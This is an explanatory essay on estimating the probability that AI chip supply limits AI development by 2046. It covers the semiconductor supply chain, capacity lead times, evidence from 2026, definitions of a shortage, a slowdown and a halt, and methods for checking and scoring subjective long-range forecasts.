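# Estimating the probability that chip supply limits AI development within twenty years

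## How AI chips are made and who makes them

Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors that only a few companies in the world can make. If those companies cannot make enough, AI development could slow down or stop for a time. Nobody can check or usefully dispute a bare estimate of, say, a 20 percent chance that this happens before the end of 2046, because one person may mean a bad year for buyers and another a decade of stagnation. To make the estimate useful, a forecaster has to define the event, split it into parts on which there is evidence, and show why the parts combine to give 20 percent and not 5 or 50. Those parts include how fast chip output can grow, how much of it AI developers will want, and how badly they would fare with less. All of them depend on facts about the industry, starting with what the chips do.

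### What compute is for

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI systems. They measure training runs in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The H100, designed by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It can in theory perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take one H100 about 1,600 years, or 100,000 of them about six days. Real runs take several times longer because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

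Chips differ in speed, so analysts count supply in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure; the result for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3. The unit is based on published specifications, and real performance can differ. By this measure, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the stock had tripled within the year.

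Serving users takes a large part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. A company short of chips can therefore protect its next big training run by cutting experiments, or protect its research by turning customers away.

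AI has improved as compute has increased because a model with more adjustable parameters, trained on more data, predicts that data more accurately, and adding either requires more compute. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that larger training runs are still producing better models. It also describes a newer method, in which a model uses extra compute to work through intermediate steps before it answers, with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Developers also improved their methods over the same years, so compute explains only part of the progress.

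### One chip from design to data center

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the main American designers of AI chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese one. They use design software from a few specialised firms. Estimates of Nvidia's share vary. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the supply chain, puts one firm's share of AI accelerators at about 86 percent. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share at 65.5 percent of the computing power that five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Google's at about 22 percent. Voronoi's total includes chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centers, which probably explains much of the gap. The disagreement matters little for total supply, because the American designers own no advanced factories and nearly all have their chips made by the same manufacturer.

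That manufacturer is the Taiwanese company TSMC. Its factories, called fabs, build billions of transistors in layers on a silicon disc called a logic wafer, then cut the wafer into dies. The logic die is the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. Most of TSMC's advanced fabs are in Taiwan, so chip supply faces a military risk as well as commercial ones.

A lithography machine draws each layer by projecting a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so its output helps limit how many advanced wafers the world can make.

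A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so chip designers surround the logic die with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of ordinary memory dies with very wide connections. The three companies that make it are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory is now the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52 to 63 percent of component costs between early 2024 and late 2025, while the logic die stayed near 13 or 14 percent.

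Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipping.

Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. Installation adds a further delay. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to put delivered hardware into use in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

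Akimitsu measures the steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + …)

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. The share for logic wafers in the table comes from *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. Squaring that share gives a minimum for the index.

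| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | about 90% | at least 8,100 | at most 1.2 |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
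| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Concentration of this kind removes the usual remedy for a shortage. When one of seven suppliers plans badly or has an accident, the other six can make up part of the loss, but no other company can do that for ASML. Concentration does not cause a shortage by itself, since a monopolist can build as much as it likes.

### How long it takes to add capacity

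TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to remarks quoted by SemiWiki, so a fab that uses an existing process takes three to five years in total. A new generation of chip technology takes longer. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei put the time from development to high-volume production at five to seven years.

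TSMC can sometimes build faster. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October call, reports that the company is adding another fab for its 3-nanometer process in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. The planned time from announcement to output is less than two years, presumably because TSMC already knows both the process and the site. This looks like the best case.

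Packaging capacity grows much faster. TSMC went from 13,000–16,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. This nearly fivefold increase in two years suggests that a packaging line has a lead time of one or two years. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. Money is also less of an obstacle for packaging. TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion on capital projects in 2026, 70 to 80 percent of it on advanced processes and 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Even so, Wei said in July that packaging was tight enough to limit customers' growth.

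The best indication of the wait for EUV machines is ASML's own planning. On TSMC's July call, an analyst noted that ASML had announced an expansion of EUV capacity the day before, for 2028, about two years away. A chipmaker that orders its machines only after finishing the building has to add that wait to its construction time. TSMC says it avoids this problem by planning with its suppliers well in advance, and in July its finance chief foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion. By October the company was describing equipment supply as tight, according to the Korean news report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026).

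Data centers are harder to give one figure for. The buildings can go up quickly. OpenAI, for example, tripled the power capacity of the data centers it uses in 2024 and again in 2025. Getting electricity takes longer. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. A new transmission line can take four to eight years. Developers can avoid most of this delay by finding spare capacity on the grid or generating power on site.

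### Why output does not jump when prices rise

Some types of DRAM, the ordinary working memory whose dies are also used to build HBM, rose in price by more than 600 percent in 2025, and supply still fell short. CNAS attributes this largely to a shortage of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where all chips are made, which take years to build. Once a fab is running near its limit, its owner can do little to raise output beyond postponing maintenance or tuning the machines, so for a few years a higher price mostly affects who gets the chips.

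Manufacturers are also slow to start building, with good reason. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three today, after repeated cycles in which companies built fabs during a boom and opened them in a slump. During the shortages that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting some, and manufacturers that treated all those orders as real demand ended up with idle capacity. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as spending on AI rose sharply, and those decisions still affect their output in 2026.

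Wei explained on the July call why demand is hard to forecast. Each customer reports its needs honestly, but they all expect to win, so "all the truth together is not a truth". A manufacturer that builds too much also pays for the empty fab itself, whereas if it builds too little, it loses some sales and its customers bear much of the damage.

TSMC does not allocate its capacity by price alone. Wei ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold price increases, saying customers could not survive them, and CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing buyers such as Apple even when they pay less. An AI company may therefore be unable to buy wafers even if it has plenty of money.

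The scarcest input also limits chip production. If factories can supply logic for ten million chips, packaging for nine million and memory for seven million, only seven million chips can be made, and producing more logic would not raise that number. Making more HBM to relieve the memory shortage leaves less memory for phones and computers, because a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM.

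Prices give no warning of shortages of some inputs. Akimitsu points out that how much an input's price affects a product's cost depends on the input's share of that cost. If memory makes up 63 percent of component costs, doubling its price raises those costs by 63 percent. Doubling the price of gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from China, would barely change the cost of a chip, even though production that needs gallium stops without it.

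AI companies can increase their supply quickly by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers took more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) later put their packaging share at 80–85 percent once TSMC had expanded. They have few other buyers left to outbid for memory and packaging. They could in principle outbid phone and computer makers for logic wafers, but taking all of them would multiply their supply about eightfold, and only once. After that, their wafer supply could grow only as fast as fab capacity, and TSMC told investors in October that its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year.

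TSMC is now building faster than that. A lead time of three to seven years can explain a shortage that lasts until the early 2030s, but not one that lasts until 2046, because manufacturers could plan, build and ramp up new capacity at least twice more by then. A shortage that long would need a further cause, such as a supplier that cannot expand at any price or demand that grows faster than every new round of building can meet.

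## What it would mean for chips to limit AI development

Chip supply can limit AI development to very different degrees. A company might wait six months for its chips, or the whole industry might fail to improve its best systems for five years because it cannot get enough chips. Delays have been common since the AI boom began in 2022, but nothing like a five-year standstill has happened. Because the probabilities differ so much, it makes sense to ask separately about a shortage, a slowdown and a halt. Answering any of these questions requires a way to tell when chips, rather than something else, are limiting AI compute.

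### The binding constraint

The binding constraint on growth in AI compute is the input of which a little more would raise the total, when more of any other input would not. The idea is easiest to see when the inputs go together in fixed proportions, as logic, memory and packaging do within a chip. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that each new AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts of data center power and costs $50,000, including its share of the server and the building. In one year factories make 20 million chips, data centers gain 36 gigawatts of power, and buyers have $1.25 trillion to spend. The power would run 24 million chips and the money would pay for 25 million. The number that go into service is the smallest of these figures:

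chips in service = min(20 million, 24 million, 25 million) = 20 million

One million extra chips would raise the total to 21 million. An extra gigawatt of power would sit unused.

Extra money would not increase the total either. If buyers had $1.25 trillion to spend on 20 million chips, the price could rise to $62,500 each, at which point every buyer would have spent its whole budget and could truthfully report that it had run out of money. But if all of them had more, the price would rise again and the number of chips would stay the same. Companies' statements about their own budgets are therefore weak evidence of what limits the total.

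A binding constraint can have a small effect. In the example, power would cap the total at 24 million chips even if chip supply were unlimited, so the chip limit lowers the total by four million, or a sixth. In other cases the reduction could be smaller.

Real proportions are looser than this. A company can keep old servers running or choose chips that use less power, and two inputs can run out at nearly the same time, so that a little more of either one barely helps. A rougher rule works better for real data. Chip production is the binding constraint if 10 percent more chips would have added more compute over the following year than 10 percent more of any other input. Chip production here includes everything needed to make the finished chip, such as memory, packaging and EUV machines, but not the other parts of the server, so a shortage of circuit boards alone would not make chips the limit.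 EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) names circuit boards and optical components as current supply problems for Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google.

No one can observe how AI would have developed in a given year with 10 percent more chips, so the evidence has to be indirect. When chips are the binding constraint, chipmakers turn away orders and buyers put finished chips into service about as fast as they arrive, whereas chips pile up in warehouses when the constraint is power.

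### Shortage, slowdown and halt

All three versions apply to the whole world, and the full period must fall before the end date. "Mainly for want of chips" means that chip production is the binding constraint for more than half of the period.

| Version | What has to happen by 31 December 2046 | Latest start | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | For at least twelve months, chip production is the binding constraint on growth in AI compute | 1 January 2046 | Refused orders, rental prices, counts of idle chips |
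| Slowdown | For at least three years, AI compute grows at less than half its 2022–2026 logarithmic rate, mainly for want of chips | 1 January 2044 | Estimates of the installed stock in H100-equivalents, with the shortage data to establish the cause |
| Halt | For at least five years, the best AI systems do not materially improve, mainly for want of chips | 1 January 2042 | Independent tests of old and new systems, with the shortage data to establish the cause |

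A twelve-month minimum excludes the brief shortages that occur when a new chip arrives late or buyers rush to order at once, but it is still easy to meet. CNAS reports that packaging was the binding constraint on AI chip production in 2023, so chips may have held back AI compute in two of the four years from 2023 to 2026. It would be surprising if the next twenty years passed without another such year, so a forecaster who gives a shortage a 95 percent probability tells readers very little about the future of AI.

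Anyone who uses rental prices to judge whether chips limit AI development should also name the index beforehand. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was 29 percent higher, at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). With a gap that large, switching indexes partway through could make a rise in prices look like a fall.

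A slowdown is measured on a logarithmic scale because compute grows by multiplication. CNAS estimates that production of AI compute is growing more than threefold a year, and Epoch AI found that the installed stock tripled in 2025. If growth turns out to average threefold a year over 2022–2026, the logarithmic rate is ln 3, or about 1.10 a year. At half that rate, about 0.55, compute would grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, each year. Over three years it would grow about 5.2-fold instead of 27-fold, doubling every 15 months instead of every seven or eight.

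A change that large should stand out from the errors in the estimates, which analysts piece together partly from company accounts. The gap must last three years because TSMC needs at least that long to build an ordinary fab and bring it to full output. A shorter gap may just be the usual wait for a new fab.

The words "mainly for want of chips" matter more than either number. Threefold growth every year for twenty years would multiply compute by about 3.5 billion, so growth will almost certainly drop below the threshold before 2046, whatever happens to the chip industry. It is less certain whether chip production will be the main constraint when that happens, or whether power, money or a lack of interest in more compute will limit growth first.

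Whether AI development has halted has to be judged by what AI systems can do, because developers can keep improving their methods with the chips they already have. Five years is longer than it usually takes to build a chip factory, and one failed method or a cautious release schedule could hardly explain a standstill that long. "Materially improve" is harder to define. A test stops being useful once the best systems score near 100 percent, so independent testers would need new tasks that the best system from five years earlier cannot solve. If the best current system solves at least a tenth of them, AI has materially improved. That threshold is arbitrary, but people can agree on it in advance. Testers could still miss an improvement if a company kept its best system private.

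If chip supply halted AI development, it would almost certainly also have slowed it, and such a slowdown would almost certainly involve a chip shortage. The probability of a halt should therefore be no higher than that of a slowdown, which should be no higher than that of a shortage. For example, it would be a mistake to give a slowdown 20 percent and a halt 25 percent.

### What happened in 2026

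CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute. It said the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 had been power for data centers.

Part of CNAS's evidence comes from rental prices. The rent on a chip normally falls as better chips come out, but CNAS found that an H100 cost more to rent in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier. An index it cites for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to more than $5.04 in March. These prices show that compute was scarce, but they are poor evidence of why. A rented chip comes with a building and a power supply, so an electricity shortage would also raise rents.

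Refused orders are better evidence, since chip designers would have little reason to ask for more wafers if data centers lacked the space or power to use their chips. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for extra capacity and did not get it. Google reportedly failed to secure enough capacity for its 2026 targets, and analysts cut their forecast of its output from four million chips to three million, citing packaging. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make the most advanced AI chips, ran at about 70 percent of planned capacity in early 2025 and at around 100 percent or more by the end of that year. Customers had booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, along with all the capacity of a planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began. Some of these orders may be inflated, as they were after the pandemic, but inflated orders alone would hardly explain production lines running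 at or above planned capacity.

Memory prices also help distinguish a chip shortage from a shortage of data center power, which would, if anything, lower them. DRAM prices rose in 2025, and prices for some NAND flash, the memory used for long-term storage, rose by more than 300 percent. A Micron executive called it the worst mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry, and the head of SK Hynix said the shortage could last until 2030. Meta decided to keep some older data centers running longer because it could not get new servers fast enough.

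CNAS also collected 16 statements by executives between October 2025 and April 2026. Nine of them name chips, wafers or memory. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was now chips again. His colleague Brad Lightcap named memory as the bottleneck in March, after power in the past. C.C. Wei of TSMC accepted the blame in January, saying that the bottleneck was his company's wafers and not electricity. The other seven statements are about compute or capacity in general and would fit a power shortage equally well. Several of the speakers also benefit if demand seems endless. Jensen Huang, for example, said that twice the compute would bring OpenAI and Anthropic four times the revenue, and his company would sell them the chips.

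The refused orders, the memory prices and Wei's admission make a good case that chip supply limited AI development in the first half of the year. In April Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, but in June he told shareholders it would take "a long time" (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). He also said that restrictions were "everywhere" and that TSMC was short of manufacturing equipment (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July, Nvidia and other chip designers still could not get all the wafers and packaging they wanted (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*).

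The evidence from September is mixed. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could "ship significantly more" AI chips than it was forecasting. According to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026), he held the forecast down partly because he doubted that customers could put the chips to use in time. Customers were waiting for data center sites, buildings and memory, which Broadcom does not supply. Of these, only memory counts as part of chip production. Tan also said he would raise the forecast if Broadcom secured more supply, so the company had more than one constraint.

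Then chip rental prices began to fall. In November, SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to other AI companies, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 percent. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX then offered to new tenants at about $5 an hour, when the market rate was $6.53. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports both moves and cites an index of rental deals in which the price of the newer B300 had fallen 24 percent since mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". In early December, brokers were saying that some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of rented servers they did not need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

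In the same weeks, TSMC ran out of wafers to sell. Wei said so at the groundbreaking for the latest phase of the company's Arizona site, and blamed the makers of chipmaking tools. *Remember his face* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials were present. ASML had already indicated in October that its planned supply would fall short of customers' needs in both 2027 and 2028, according to *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). TSMC also added $100 billion to its plans for the Arizona site, for a potential total of $365 billion (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*), but the new money will produce no wafers for years.

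These reports concern different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. A wafer in production now becomes part of a finished chip about four months later, and customers are already booking capacity for 2028. Rents depend on the chips in service today. They had also been very high, and Parekh notes that the rent on a B200 was up 48 percent since late August. A drop from that peak is compatible with chips still being the binding constraint in November. If rents keep falling and servers stay unsold into the spring, the shortage of chips in service will have ended, even if TSMC is still turning orders away.

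The twelve months that began with Wei's statement in January 2026 end in January 2027. That period probably meets the definition of a shortage, though there is some doubt about its last quarter. If it does, the shortage question will be answered twenty years early. A forecaster interested in the future should instead ask whether a new shortage will begin after this one ends.

The year 2026 does not qualify as a slowdown, because CNAS's figure of more than threefold annual growth is far above the threshold of about 1.73, and a slowdown has to last three years. The best AI systems improved rapidly throughout the year, particularly in mathematics and software. Demand for compute grew faster than supply. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April, and the company tightened its usage limits at peak hours. Companies that could not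 get all the compute they wanted still had far more than the year before.

### Hard cases

Chips can be expensive even when money limits AI development. This may soon happen. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the prices customers pay for AI have plunged, borrowing costs are rising, and businesses' spending on AI has slowed sharply even as their use of it has surged. A period does not count as chip-limited if developers cannot afford chips that factories are ready to make. The test is what would happen if buyers as a group had another $100 billion. Money is the limit if factories would fill the extra orders within a year, and chips are the limit if the price would rise but output would not. The one-year cutoff is necessary because over ten years the extra money could pay for new fabs.

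A permanent rise in the cost of making chips also does not count as a shortage if buyers can still get as many chips as they are willing to pay for. Because TSMC does not ration its wafers by price alone, a refused order is a better sign of a shortage than a high price.

Power may run out before chips do. A period in which finished chips sit unused for lack of electricity does not count as chip-limited, however slowly compute grows. But one shortage can cause another. CNAS points out that a company expecting to be short of power will order fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand. When the power becomes available a few years later, there may be too few chips. Those later years count as chip-limited, because the classification depends on which input is scarce at the time, not why. Tracing each shortage to its origin would have no clear stopping point, since the chip shortage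 of 2026 goes back partly to cautious investment in 2023 and 2024.

Companies can face different constraints at the same time. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern, while OpenAI's executives said early in 2026 that theirs had shifted from power to chips. Only the effect on the world total matters here. If companies with spare power can use every additional chip, chip production is the binding constraint, even though some chips elsewhere are waiting for a grid connection.

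Export controls can reduce one country's supply of chips without reducing the world's. In March 2026, when uncertainty over American rules held up sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved its capacity at TSMC to a newer chip, Vera Rubin, for which it had orders from American companies. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected new American rules to make more advanced chips available in the United States by stopping Chinese companies from using them in Southeast Asian data centers. A shortage confined to China therefore does not count, although it matters a great deal to Chinese developers and deserves a separate question. Controls would count if they reduced world output enough to meet one of the definitions, for example by cutting a major chipmaker off from the machines it needs.

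It is better to exclude a treaty that capped chip production, although this is the most debatable case. On a literal reading it should count, because chips would be scarce and compute would grow slowly. But governments would be limiting AI on purpose by restricting chips, and information about fabs, memory or lead times does not help estimate how likely they are to do so. Including the treaty would combine two unrelated judgments in one number, and a reader who disagreed with the total could not tell which to dispute. A war that destroyed fabs would count, because the world would be unable to make the chips rather than forbidden to. So would a shortage that outlasted a treaty because manufacturers had closed fabs while it was in force. An investor who cares only about how much compute will exist in 2040 can estimate the chance of a treaty separately and add it in.

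Finally, developers might build everything they set out to build before chip supply limits them. Even if they did so by 2032, and no shortage since 2027 had lasted a year, the question would stay open until the end of 2046, because developers do not share a single goal and companies with very capable systems may want far more chips to run them. A slowdown that began in 2038 would still count. If systems stopped improving because nobody wanted better ones, or because no better ones were possible, that would not be a halt in the sense used here, since more chips would not have helped.

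## What an informal probability says and how far to trust it

Someone who gives a slowdown a 20 percent chance before the end of 2046 is stating a degree of belief, or subjective probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the classic analysis, in which your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If a ticket pays $100 in the event of a slowdown, a person who believes 20 percent should be glad to buy it for $15, glad to sell it for $25, and indifferent at $20. Someone who says 20 percent but would not buy the ticket for $5 probably does not hold that degree of belief.

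Real bets are a less direct measure of probability, because money spent on a ticket today could earn interest until 2046, and a payout may be worth more or less to the winner in a world where the event has happened. The Encyclopedia mentions a man who bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and would have won a million pounds if the world had ended. It is simpler to imagine a bet that both sides settle in 2046 and ask what price seems fair.

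A degree of belief is different from a frequency. A casino can count how often a roulette wheel lands on red, but the years 2027 to 2046 will happen only once. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* uses the 2016 American presidential election to explain that, on a strict frequency view, nobody can say anything rigorous about the probability of a one-time event. The betting definition avoids that problem, and past frequencies can still serve as evidence.

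It is also different from the output of a model. Suppose a simulation of the chip industry ends in a slowdown in 2,000 of 10,000 runs. That 20 percent is only as good as the model's assumptions. A forecaster who gives the model a 70 percent chance of being roughly right, and who would otherwise put a slowdown at 40 percent, should answer 26 percent:

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%

Many people prefer to give a range, such as 10 to 30 percent. They may mean that they would buy a ticket paying $100 if chip supply limits AI development within twenty years for less than $10, sell it for more than $30 and refuse to trade in between. They may also mean that they expect their estimate to move within that range as they learn more. Both are reasonable, but the range differs from an opinion poll's margin of error because no later count will reveal the true probability. When a decision cannot wait, someone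 who finds 10 and 30 percent equally plausible should pay the same $20 for the ticket as someone who is sure of 20 percent, although more research is more likely to change the first person's estimate.

### Checks that cost nothing

Anyone can check today whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, even though nobody can yet score a forecast for 2046. The definitions require that a shortage be at least as likely as a slowdown, and a slowdown at least as likely as a halt. Suppose a forecaster breaks this rule by pricing the slowdown ticket at $20 and a similar ticket on a halt at $25. An opponent can buy the slowdown ticket from her for $20 and sell her the halt ticket for $25, which puts him $5 ahead. He keeps the $5 if neither event happens. He also keeps it if AI development halts, because a halt would almost certainly involve a slowdown, so both tickets would pay $100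 and cancel out. If development only slows, she owes him another $100.

Philosophers call such a set of bets, which loses money whatever happens, a Dutch book. The Encyclopedia reports two theorems that together show a person is vulnerable to a Dutch book exactly when their betting prices break the rules of probability. Avoiding a Dutch book is a low standard, though, since a person who gives all three events a probability of 99 percent also meets it.

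Another check is to ask for the probability of the opposite, preferably on a different day. If someone assigns 20 percent to a slowdown and 70 percent to "no slowdown by the end of 2046", the missing 10 percent is usually for a case they have not classified, such as a treaty that caps chip production or a collapse in demand. Both count as no slowdown under the definitions used here.

The most revealing check is to compare the ten-year and twenty-year answers. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the chance of a slowdown by the end of 2046 at 20 percent. A few days later, she puts the chance of one by the end of 2036 at 18 percent. The longer period has the higher probability, as it must, but only 2 percentage points are left for the second decade. Her answers imply an 82 percent chance of no slowdown by the end of 2036. If there is none by then, the chance of one in the second decade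 is 2/82, or about 2.4 percent.

She could have a good reason for this, for example that new factories will have removed the danger by then. But when a colleague asks, she says the risk is about the same every year. That does not fit both of her answers. A slowdown has to last three years, so it must begin in one of the seven years from 2027 to 2033 to be complete by the end of 2036, and in one of the 17 years from 2027 to 2043 to be complete by the end of 2046. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per year that a slowdown begins, given that none has begun yet. If h is constant, then:

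P(by 2036) = 1 − (1 − h)<sup>7</sup>

P(by 2046) = 1 − (1 − h)<sup>17</sup>

If she answers 18 percent for 2036, the implied hazard rate is about 2.8 percent a year, which would make her answer for 2046 about 38 percent. If she keeps 20 percent for 2046, the hazard rate is about 1.3 percent a year, and her answer for 2036 should fall to 9 percent.

The formula cannot tell her which answer to change, so she goes back to her reasons. Before giving the ten-year answer she had been reading about the orders TSMC refused in 2026, and she had really been thinking about a shortage. Compute kept growing fast during that shortage, so it is weak evidence for a slowdown. She lowers her answer for 2036 to 10 percent. A constant hazard rate would then imply a 14 percent chance of a slowdown in the following decade if none has come before, but she expects more suppliers by that time and says 12. Her new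 total is

1 − 0.90 × 0.88 ≈ 21%

The total has barely changed. But it now has two parts, with a reason for each, and a critic can attack either of them.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events to which they give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Testing this takes many forecasts, and good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any of them. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to every event that happens and 20 percent to every event that does not is far more useful, though less well calibrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mentions this possibility.

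The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − x)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04 if the event does not occur and 0.64 if it does. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

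Old forecasts are often too vague to score in this way, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses a rare set that was precise enough. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected these forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Fifteen participants across the two rounds counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and nine in the second round counted as experts on borders. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points.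 About 65 percent of all their answers were zero.

The table compares their average Brier scores with those of a rule that gives every case the same probability, equal to how often such events happened. The rule has an unfair advantage because nobody knew those rates beforehand.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: simple rule | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: simple rule | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
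|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear experts did well even 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a probability of 72 percent to the cases that happened and 9 percent to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. Expertise did not help on border questions. Experts gave 37 percent to the changes that happened within 25 years and 14 percent to the rest, and non-experts did about as well. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew two and a half times faster on border questions than on nuclear ones.

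Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on better-understood science than moving a border does. Part of the chip question is like forecasting a bomb. Fabs and EUV machines have long lead times, so an engineer can say a good deal about what output is possible in 2032. Forecasting how much compute AI companies will want in 2040 is more like forecasting a border change, and probably harder.

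The study is small, and the researchers chose slow-moving topics to give the forecasters a fair chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, measured the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that happened than to a randomly chosen case that did not. On the 25-year nuclear questions, this was 97 percent for specialists and 89 percent for generalists. The article concludes that the questions were probably easy and the participants probably gifted. AI chips have changed far more in the past five years than the list of nuclear powers did in 25, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a chip forecaster should expect.

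The study also found that most people who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance within five years gave lower probabilities for 10 and 25 years than their five-year answer would imply at a constant hazard rate. The forecaster in the example made the same mistake. Averaging several people's forecasts gave better results than the typical individual's forecast, with the largest improvement at 25 years.

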